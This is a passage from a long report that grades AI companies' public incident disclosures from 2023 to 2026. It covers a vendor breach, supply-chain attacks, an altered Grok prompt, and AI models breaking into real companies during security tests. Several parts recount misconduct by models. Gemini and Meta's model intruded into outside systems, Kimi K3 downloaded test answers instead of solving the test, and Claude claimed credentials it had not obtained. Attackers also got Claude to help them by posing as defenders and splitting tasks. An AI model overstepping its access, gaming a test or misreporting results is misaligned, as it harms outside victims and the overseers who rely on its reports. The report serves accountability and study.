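The executives told staff about the intrusion just weeks after OpenAI published its report on the ChatGPT bug. Users were already posting screenshots of the bug, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet, but nobody outside the company knew about the intrusion. Two incidents are too few to establish a habit, and OpenAI had a good reason to treat the bug differently, because it exposed customers' data. Still, a company's published reports are an incomplete measure of its candour, because they leave out the incidents it chose not to report.

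### The Mixpanel notice and its correction

In November 2025, an attacker breached Mixpanel, an analytics company that supplied OpenAI. Mixpanel recorded how people used the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's API, which connects their software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (26 November 2025) says that Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November, and that the attacker had exported a dataset containing information about OpenAI's users. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* dates the detection to 8 November and describes the attack as "smishing", or phishing by text message. The two dates may refer to different stages of the discovery.

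OpenAI published its notice on 26 November, one day after it received a copy of the stolen dataset. Mixpanel had already told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI did not disclose when. If that warning came soon after 9 November, users waited as long as 17 days for the notice. OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for waiting, since it could not tell whose data the attacker had taken until it saw the dataset, but readers cannot judge the delay without the date of the warning. OpenAI never followed the notice with a fuller report.

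The notice was useful to the people affected. OpenAI listed what the attacker might have taken: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites and account identifiers. It said no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details were taken, warned users to expect convincing phishing messages, and explained how to check whether a message was genuine. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* noted that OpenAI had given more detail about the impact than Mixpanel, which did not mention what kinds of data were involved. Mixpanel also told readers that anyone it had not contacted was unaffected. It meant this for its business customers, such as OpenAI, but OpenAI's own users could easily have thought it applied to them.

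OpenAI initially misstated who was affected. SecurityWeek quoted its original statement that "Users of ChatGPT and other products were not impacted." On 19 December, 23 days after the first notice, OpenAI added a dated note at the top of the page saying that the breach had also affected "a limited number" of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website.

OpenAI corrected its page much faster than Microsoft had in the case of the stolen signing key, but it described the change misleadingly. In a note it called a "clarification", OpenAI wrote that the original page had referred to "API users" and now included an additional sentence about ChatGPT users. It didn't mention that it had removed the statement that ChatGPT users were not affected. A reader today would think OpenAI had forgotten to mention ChatGPT users, when it had told them they were not affected.

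OpenAI also said it had identified all the affected users and notified them in its original round of messages. If so, those ChatGPT users received a correct private warning while the public notice was wrong. Anyone who compared the two could reasonably have concluded that the private message was fake, especially since OpenAI was warning people about phishing at the time.

It also means that OpenAI had the right list of people when it described them incorrectly. The most likely explanation is careless labelling. The staff who wrote the notice may have assumed that everyone in data from the API website was an API user. OpenAI had little to gain from hiding the ChatGPT users, because their data was the same type as the API users' data and none of it was very sensitive.

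OpenAI did not say how many people were affected. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) put the number in the thousands. The article covered a suit that a California resident filed against both companies on 1 December. The suit was pending when OpenAI corrected its page, which may be one reason it called the change a "clarification". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reported in May that the plaintiff had dropped the case but kept the right to refile it.

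The notice is weakest on the cause. OpenAI stressed that this was not a breach of its own systems, announced that it had stopped using Mixpanel, and promised stricter security requirements for all its suppliers. In a Q&A, it said it had used Mixpanel to understand how people used its product, but it did not explain why that required sending Mixpanel their names and email addresses. Without those, the dataset would have been far less useful for phishing. OpenAI decided what to share with Mixpanel, and it published nothing about that decision.

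### Axios and TanStack

OpenAI was more candid about causes in two notices from spring 2026. Both concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that many companies build into their own.

The first attack involved Axios, a widely used software library. On 31 March an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version of it. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), which OpenAI dated 10 April, explained that this process helped to sign the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT. The process had access to a signing certificate, which Macs use to confirm that an application comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could try to pass off malicious software as ChatGPT.

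OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and concluded, partly from the timing of steps in the process, that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate. It treated the certificate as stolen anyway and asked Mac users to update their applications by 8 May. OpenAI explained that it was not cancelling the old certificate immediately because doing so could block the first launch of legitimate copies of its applications on Macs, and because it had already blocked Apple's approval of new software signed with that certificate.

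OpenAI said the root cause was its own misconfiguration. The process identified a component by a label that can later point to different code, instead of specifying an exact version. It also had no minimum waiting period before accepting newly released packages, so it could install a malicious release before anyone had time to notice it. Other engineering teams can check their own systems for the same two mistakes. The notice is less helpful on timing. It came ten days after the attack, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "recently identified" the problem, so readers cannot tell how many of those days came after detection.

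The TanStack attack followed on 11 May, less than six weeks after the Axios attack. OpenAI announced on 13 May that it had affected two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) omits the date of the attack, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* gives it. The attacker got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could use and stole what OpenAI called "limited credential material", meaning things like passwords and keys. OpenAI wrote that the attacker took no other information or code from those repositories. It also said it had found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or altered its software.

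The most candid passage in the notice connects the two attacks. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing new protections in stages, including the waiting period for new packages. These would have prevented the two devices from downloading the malicious package, but OpenAI had not yet applied them to those devices. OpenAI published this within two days of the second attack, even though outsiders would probably never have discovered it and it invites the complaint that OpenAI should have moved faster after the first.

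OpenAI was less forthcoming about the certificates. The repositories contained signing certificates for its applications, so it had to replace them and ask Mac users to update again, this time by 12 June. The previous deadline had passed three days before the TanStack attack. OpenAI did not explain why it still kept certificates in repositories that these two devices could reach, when the Axios attack had just shown how much trouble an exposed certificate could cause. It pointed instead to a broader shift towards attacks on shared software, which is real but does not explain that decision.

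OpenAI also did not say whether the attacker took the certificates. It wrote only that the repositories "included" them and that its signing keys were "impacted". After the Axios attack, it had answered the same question directly and given its reasons. The main text of the TanStack notice mentions certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, while the questions and answers add Android. OpenAI did not say how many repositories or credentials were involved.

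Gaps like these are understandable in a notice that OpenAI wrote in two days. Its grade for speed is middling because it did not publish a full report afterwards, like the one from Grafana Labs. OpenAI has not published when the malicious package reached the two devices or when its staff noticed.

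## DeepSeek, xAI and Meta: short statements and silence

Even OpenAI's weaker notices were published pages that readers could examine. Most of what the public knows about incidents at several of its competitors came from security researchers, journalists or a few sentences on social media.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suddenly became famous for R1, a model it claimed was as good as ChatGPT and needed far less computing power. Researchers at Wiz, which had also examined Microsoft's stolen signing key, checked how well DeepSeek protected its systems. They listed about 30 of its public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

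The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included secret keys, details of DeepSeek's internal systems and users' conversations in plain text. A visitor could also run commands on the database, and Wiz thought an attacker might have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz's researchers did not try this and stopped after listing what the database contained.

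Wiz wrote that it told DeepSeek immediately and that DeepSeek "promptly secured" the database. Wiz did not say how it reached the company or how long the repair took. Fortune (2025) and SecurityWeek's *Unprotected DeepSeek Database Exposed Chats, Other Sensitive Information* relied on Wiz for the facts. It is unclear whether DeepSeek ever published its own account, so grading its candour would be guesswork.

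Wiz's account is technically detailed, but Wiz could describe only the exposure it found. The date of the earliest log entry doesn't show when the database became public. Only DeepSeek could say how long the database had been open and whether anyone else had copied the conversations. Users needed those answers more than the technical details, especially since Wiz had found the database so easily.

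A few days earlier, a flood of hostile traffic had disrupted new user registration at DeepSeek, according to Candid.Technology's *DeepSeek data leak exposes internal logs, chat histories and API keys*. People who couldn't sign up would have noticed that problem, but users whose conversations were in the open database couldn't have known about the exposure until Wiz published its findings.

### xAI and the altered prompt

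On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The following night, xAI posted that there had been "an unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. xAI said in the post, which Gizmodo quoted, that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

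xAI also admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and promised new checks on employees who edit the prompt. The Decoder (2025) noted that Grok's prompts had since appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Outsiders can therefore look for later changes, provided that xAI publishes the version it actually uses.

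This episode arguably fits the federal definition of a security incident, even though it looks like a malfunction. Someone without authority altered a system that thousands of people were reading. xAI handled the timing well. It explained the problem within two days and gave the time of the change, which OpenAI did not do for the malicious package that reached its employees' devices.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. That is the least important omission, because a blameless postmortem would also leave it out. But a postmortem would explain how a change could get past review and reach the public, and how long the altered prompt stayed in use. The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI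 had not clarified whether the same change was responsible, so readers couldn't tell how much of Grok's behaviour the explanation covered.

xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder. Two such changes in about three months suggest that whatever xAI did after the first was not enough. OpenAI volunteered a similar failing when it linked the TanStack attack to its unfinished repairs after the Axios incident. xAI's account would have been more convincing if it had made a similar link to the February incident.

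In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic and racist responses, and xAI reversed changes it had made to the prompt. The reversal suggests that the company's own instructions were at least part of the cause, which would make it harder to blame a rogue employee. That month xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, without publishing any safety testing. Fortune (2025) asked whether xAI had a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, or would publish one, and received no answer.

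### Meta's statement of August 2026

The technology news site The Information first reported on 5 August 2026 that a Meta model had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters published an early version of the story, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026), before Meta had answered the news agency's questions. Meta confirmed the incident the same day in a statement to reporters.

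In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", a Tel Aviv company that runs security tests on AI models for several developers. Meta said the error had given one of its models internet access, and the model had then used a flaw in another organisation's service to break in, much as other companies' models had done. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed intrusions by their models, and the comparison let Meta refer readers to those incidents without describing its own.

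SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) noted that Meta did not identify the model. The Information's sources named it as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal systems. Meta had not confirmed the alterations when ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* appeared a few days later. Whether they occurred matters to the victim, which would have to find and undo any changes. Meta did disclose, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, that the test had told the model to attack a fictitious company and the model attacked a real one whose website used the same name.

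A Meta spokesperson promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). ComplexDiscovery noted a few days later that Meta had not released a full incident report, and none appears to have followed.

A letter to Meta from a US senator, Blunt Rochester (2026), works well as a list of what the statement lacked. Writing on 7 August, she asked for:

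- a timeline with clock times, including when and how Meta detected the intrusion
- the date on which Meta told the victim
- whether Meta's staff had been watching the test as it ran
- whether Meta had notified any federal agency
- whether Meta was confident that it knew the full extent of the access
- any earlier cases, and why Meta had not disclosed them

She requested answers by 7 September. Meta could have published short factual answers to most of these questions without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

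Meta's account also attributes the cause only to its supplier. Irregular agreed that the fault lay in its test environment, and told Reuters that the incident was neither a "sandbox escape" nor "a sophisticated cyber action". That may be right, since a model with an open internet connection doesn't need to escape a sandbox to get online. But a person familiar with the matter told the news site Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had a different understanding of how the tests would run (Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). If so, what Meta asked of Irregular and failed to check was part of the cause, just as OpenAI's choice of what to send Mixpanel was part of that breach.

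### Google's seven weeks

Google said nothing until The Wall Street Journal found out that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September 2026. Sabin reported that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system, and used login details from a public code repository to get into the other two. One real company had the same name as the test's fictional target.

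Irregular said that in late July it had warned all the AI companies involved. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) compares what the four did next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents by 5 August. Google was the last to do so, about seven weeks after the warning.

Google said Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real, that it did no damage, and that Google's staff had contacted the affected companies. Google did not name those companies, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) noted that it did not identify the version of Gemini either. It is also unclear when the companies were told. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Google had worked with its testing partner, Irregular, on changes to Irregular's procedures, which again makes the repair, and by implication the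 fault, Irregular's.

The grades below cover the three incidents for which there is a company statement to assess.

| Incident | Start | First notice | Speed | Technical detail | Root cause | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Grok prompt | 14 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 | Good | Middling | Middling | Poor |
| Meta model's intrusion | Not published | 5 August 2026 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
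| Gemini's intrusions | May 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Middling |

Meta gets a low grade for speed because it knew of the incident but confirmed it only after a journalist had the story. The grade may look harsh, since Meta spoke within a week or two of Irregular's warning and might have been preparing a notice. Google gets a better grade for scope because it confirmed the number of victims and the month.

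### Reasons for saying little

Google's reason, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), was that it felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. The argument has some merit, because another announcement would not have helped anyone fix a vulnerability. Anthropic had publicly described the flaw in the tests by the time Irregular had warned everyone, or very soon afterwards, and Irregular says it fixed the problem weeks before Google spoke.

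The claim that Gemini did no damage is harder to assess, because Google did not describe what it had checked. Victims who don't notice an intrusion also can't dispute a company's finding that it did no harm. ComplexDiscovery reported that Anthropic had reached two organisations about intrusions by its own models, and neither had noticed them. Google's engineering guide also lists a monitoring failure as a reason to write a postmortem, and here Google learned of the intrusions from a contractor about two months after they happened. Google may well have written a postmortem and kept it internal.

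The law let the companies decide how much to disclose. ComplexDiscovery describes the federal framework for private test environments as voluntary, and Blunt Rochester's letter called for disclosure obligations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), writing to the Senate with other advocacy groups two days before Google's confirmation, complained that commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". However, Anthropic and OpenAI published more under the same federal rules, so the lack of a legal duty doesn't explain why Google chose to stay quiet.

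Press attention seems to explain more. Meta and Google both spoke when journalists already had the story. xAI explained the altered prompt when its results were visible to anyone on X, but ignored Fortune's questions about a safety document that outsiders couldn't see. These are few cases, but OpenAI's handling of its two incidents in early 2023 fits the pattern.

Companies also had reason to expect that disclosure would bring official scrutiny. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats sent letters demanding explanations to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had disclosed intrusions in July (Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to keep its records. OpenAI's incident was the more serious one, which probably explains much of this attention, and Meta also faced some questions.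 Still, other companies could see in August that most of the official letters had gone to the companies that disclosed first.

DeepSeek's position is different because it answers mainly to Chinese authorities. It may have reported the open database to them in confidence, in which case foreign users would not have seen the report. Nationality is a poor general explanation, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices as a whole, failed xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The index does not specifically measure candour about incidents. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July, shortly before it issued its few sentences about the intrusion.

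### Companies that have reported nothing

No Google incidents from these tests had been published until 18 September, four months after Gemini entered three companies' systems. Irregular knew about the intrusions but did not disclose them. In August it declined to tell reporters whether there had been cases beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and then published a review that used words like "several" and "a handful" instead of a total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected to Irregular's argument that cases with the same underlying fault were not separate incidents. He was right, because each victim has its own systems to check. Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality, but it could have given a number without naming anyone.

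Companies may also be unaware of their own incidents. Anthropic found its first three only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that brought the total to four. Google learned of the Gemini incident from Irregular, and its reported comments do not mention a wider search of its own records. Meta said it was investigating its one incident but has not made clear whether it looked for others.

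Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, normally have no records of those runs to search. In August 2026 a US testing firm, Frontier Security, found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had downloaded the answers to a security test from GitHub instead of solving it. ComplexDiscovery explains that the test's network settings allowed this, so the model had not escaped. Reports about such models will often have to come from whoever ran the test.

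xAI does not appear to have said whether it searched its test records after July 2026. It may have searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never looked, and its silence is consistent with all three.

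## Anthropic's reports on service faults, leaks and misuse, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic is very open about some kinds of incident and says little about others. When its Claude models gave poor answers for weeks, it explained the causes in enough detail for outside engineers to dispute the fixes. When it exposed its own files and code, and when unauthorized users gained access to a model it considered dangerous, it gave reporters a few sentences. Its reports on misuse of Claude give an intermediate amount of detail.

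### Three bugs in August 2025

In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent, and some accused Anthropic of weakening its models to cope with demand. Anthropic acknowledged a problem on 9 September in a public status log entry, *Model output quality* (2025). In a blog post about the entry, the software developer Willison (2025) noted that the company had already reported a fault in its Opus 4 and 4.1 models that lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic's full report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), followed on 17 September and described three overlapping bugs.

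The longest-running bug sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version able to read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user who reached the wrong server once would probably be sent back there, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The bug affected few requests made through Amazon or Google, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon and less than 0.0004% on Google.

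On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English text, and code contained obvious errors. The fault lasted three days for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips. A language model writes by scoring the possible next words and choosing among the best. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the best ones, and the compiler bug sometimes made it drop the top candidate. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and thought it had probably affected some requests to two other models. It did not say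 what share of requests this bug affected or what share received corrupted answers.

Anthropic was frank about why it took so long to notice the problem. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) quotes its admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic disclosed this missed signal even though few readers would have noticed the omission.

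Users waited 35 days from the start of the routing bug to the notice of 9 September. On 2 September Anthropic had reversed the change that corrupted answers, so its staff knew of at least part of the problem a week before the notice. The notice was less candid than the postmortem. It said the routing bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which was true for most of August, but the bug affected 16% of requests in one hour and 30% of Claude Code's users. It also called the bug resolved, although the postmortem shows that repair work continued until 18 September.

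The postmortem included code, so outside engineers could judge the repairs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes praise from an engineer at OpenAI and a good objection from the programmer Mike Hearn. Hearn pointed out that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed results for someone to read, and that its main remedy was to run more evaluations. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, apologised on LinkedIn and mentioned capacity problems through much of July and August, which the postmortem did not cover.

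### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code started again in early March 2026. By mid-April they had become what Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described as a backlash from some of the company's most prolific users. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

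- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It restored the old setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug discarded the reasoning at every turn from then on, so Claude carried on working while forgetting why it had started. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
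- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep most final answers to 100 words, which made Claude worse at coding. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the problems users reported varied widely depending on when they used Claude Code and what they used it for. Anthropic said it was hard at first to distinguish these complaints from ordinary grumbling.

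Anthropic's tests had again failed to catch the faults, and the company explained how. The forgetting bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce. The word limit passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set after the complaints. Anthropic reported that when it gave the faulty code to two of its own models to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. It promised slower releases and broader testing of every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and said more of its staff would use the same version as customers. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which the forgetting bug had probably been using up.

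The April account is weaker than the September one on scope. Anthropic listed the affected products and models but did not say what share of users was affected. It also did not mention that it had promised more sensitive evaluations after the bugs of August 2025. The causes were different, but a reader would want to know whether those evaluations existed by March and, if so, why they did not help.

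Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This claim is defensible because the model itself did not change on 4 March. But Anthropic deliberately chose a default setting that was slightly less intelligent in its own tests, and most users kept it. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and later called it the wrong choice.

The account also came late. It mentions no earlier announcement of the forgetting bug, which Anthropic had spent over a week tracing and had fixed 13 days before. LeadDev criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, and argued that users had needed notice while it was happening. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Paying users had the better argument, because a two-line warning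 in early April would have let them stop looking for the fault in their own work.

### Three leaks in four weeks

On 26 March, while users were complaining about Claude Code, Nolan (2026) revealed in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the company had left unpublished documents in a publicly searchable data store. They included plans for an invitation-only event for chief executives and a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos, which the draft described as an unprecedented cybersecurity risk. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge researcher who examined the store at Fortune's request, counted nearly 3,000 files that had not appeared on Anthropic's public pages.

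Quartz reported that Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted the company. Anthropic blamed a configuration error in an external tool for managing web content, and called this "human error". Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson also confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change". Part of the company's response to the leak therefore served as a product announcement. The coverage does not show how long the store had been open or whether anyone else had copied the files.

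Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Version 2.1.88, released through the npm registry, contained a file from which anyone could recover nearly 2,000 source files and more than 512,000 lines of code. After users noticed, a spokesperson told CNBC that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed, that the cause was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that Anthropic was taking measures to prevent a repeat (The Hacker News, 2026).

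The phrase "not a security breach" is accurate in a narrow sense because nobody broke in, but Anthropic still published code it had meant to keep private. In its statement, Anthropic did not explain what the measures were or why one mistake was enough to release the code. BeyondMachines reported that outside programmers had found a similar exposure in a version of Claude Code from February 2025. If that is correct, the release process had failed in the same way before, and Anthropic left that out of its statement.

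Three weeks later, Anthropic published its long account of why Claude Code had become forgetful. The two incidents involved the same program, and the company clearly had people who could explain its releases in detail. It doesn't appear to have published a comparable account of either March leak.

The unauthorised use of Mythos was more serious. Anthropic had released the model, as Mythos Preview, to only a limited number of companies because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who feared reprisal. The group also supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

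The group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It worked out where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models (Fortune, 2026). The group had reportedly used Mythos regularly for purposes other than hacking, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

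Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. This was a reasonable first statement, since the company named the reported route and did not claim the investigation was over. But the company did not say how many people had used the model, what they had asked it to do, or whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg called, which were the most important questions for anyone worried about the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever published its findings.

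### The espionage report and its critics

Anthropic said more about misuse. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, its 13-page report from November 2025, describes spies who used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. During a ten-day investigation, it banned the accounts, contacted the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

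The report includes some unflattering details. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic also admitted that the attackers' pretence had kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign. It didn't publish the campaign's start date, so readers cannot tell how long the attackers went unnoticed.

Security researchers complained that they could do little with the report. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools could detect. Another security specialist, who writes as djnn, found none of the details such reports usually contain, including web domains, file fingerprints and the names of the attackers' tools. The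 Stack, which quoted djnn, added that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in its own report on suspected Chinese hackers using AI.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the public. Private sharing reaches many of the organisations best able to use the information and may avoid warning the attackers. But organisations without such an agreement could not check their own systems for them, and outsiders could not test Anthropic's claims. SC Media pointed out that victims and governments often need time before they can confirm an attack. That is a good reason not to dismiss the report, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't publish indicators it already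 had.

Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives as well. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun worked for a competitor, but the suspicion of exaggeration had some basis. Anthropic's public summary called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein told CyberScoop that people had done the hardest part of the operation, building the system that directed Claude, and that Claude waited for a person to review its findings before it began testing a target's defences. The full report describes these human approvals, so Anthropic oversold the finding but did not hide the facts.

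Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in.

Anthropic corrected one error promptly and openly. It wrote in its public summary of the attack that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak, which made the attack sound far faster than it was. The next day it added a dated note giving both the wrong wording and the right one, which was thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". OpenAI was much less open when it corrected its Mixpanel notice a month later.

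Anthropic has since published more useful misuse reports. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), released in September, covers eight months of cases and says the company believes it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse" of its services. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September report includes indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded it, although it gives no overall figures for misuse. The indicators are for the newer cases, and Anthropic does not seem to have released those for the 2025 campaign.

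### Why faults get fuller reports than leaks

| Incident | Start | First notice | Speed | Technical detail | Root cause | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bugs in Claude | 5 August 2025 | 9 September 2025 | Good | Good | Good | Middling |
| Espionage campaign | Not published | 13 November 2025 | Poor | Middling | Middling | Middling |
| Claude Code's decline | 4 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | Poor | Good | Good | Middling |
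| Mythos draft leak | Not published | 26 March 2026 | Middling | Poor | Middling | Poor |
| Claude Code source leak | By 31 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Middling | Poor | Middling | Middling |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos | April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | Middling | Poor | Poor | Middling |

Anthropic gets better grades for speed on the leaks than on two of the incidents it explained at length, because it answered reporters about the leaks the same day. The grade for the unauthorised use of Mythos would fall to poor if it turns out that Anthropic knew before Bloomberg called. The poor grade for the espionage campaign is somewhat harsh, since the public needed early notice less than the targets did.

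Anthropic's reports on service faults give far more technical detail and explain root causes far more fully than its reports on leaks and misuse. One likely reason is that customers could see the faults for themselves, and some already suspected Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose. Anthropic denied this in both postmortems, but those customers were unlikely to accept a bare denial. Dates, code and an account of the failed tests gave them something to check. The leaks of drafts and source code did no obvious harm to customers, who had nothing to repair and less reason to demand an explanation.

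Commercial interest also favors detailed reports on service faults and misuse over detailed reports on leaks. A good postmortem can win back annoyed subscribers and impress engineers at other companies. A report on misuse shows that the company is watching for criminals, and also that its model is powerful enough for spies to want to use it. One consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the espionage report as "90% Flex 10% Value". A detailed report on a leak would mostly show that a company asking to be trusted with dangerous models had been careless with its own files.

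Legal caution may explain some of the silence about Mythos, since Anthropic might have had a dispute with its contractor or wanted to help a prosecution. A full account could also have shown others how to get in, at least until Anthropic had closed the route. These reasons hardly apply to the source code leak, because the mistake was Anthropic's own, the code was already public, and the company said no customer data was involved.

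Habit may matter too. Anthropic published both postmortems on its engineering blog, and the September one names its author and thanks the engineers who helped, whereas unnamed spokespeople dealt with the leaks. Embarrassment alone doesn't explain the difference, because in July 2026 Anthropic volunteered a report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on intrusions by its own models during tests.

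## Hugging Face's disclosures of 2024 and July 2026

Like Anthropic, Hugging Face has published both sparse and very detailed accounts of its incidents. In May 2024, it warned users in a short notice that an intruder might have taken passwords and keys they had stored on its site. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, it published one of the most detailed intrusion reports by any AI company.

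### The Spaces notice of May 2024

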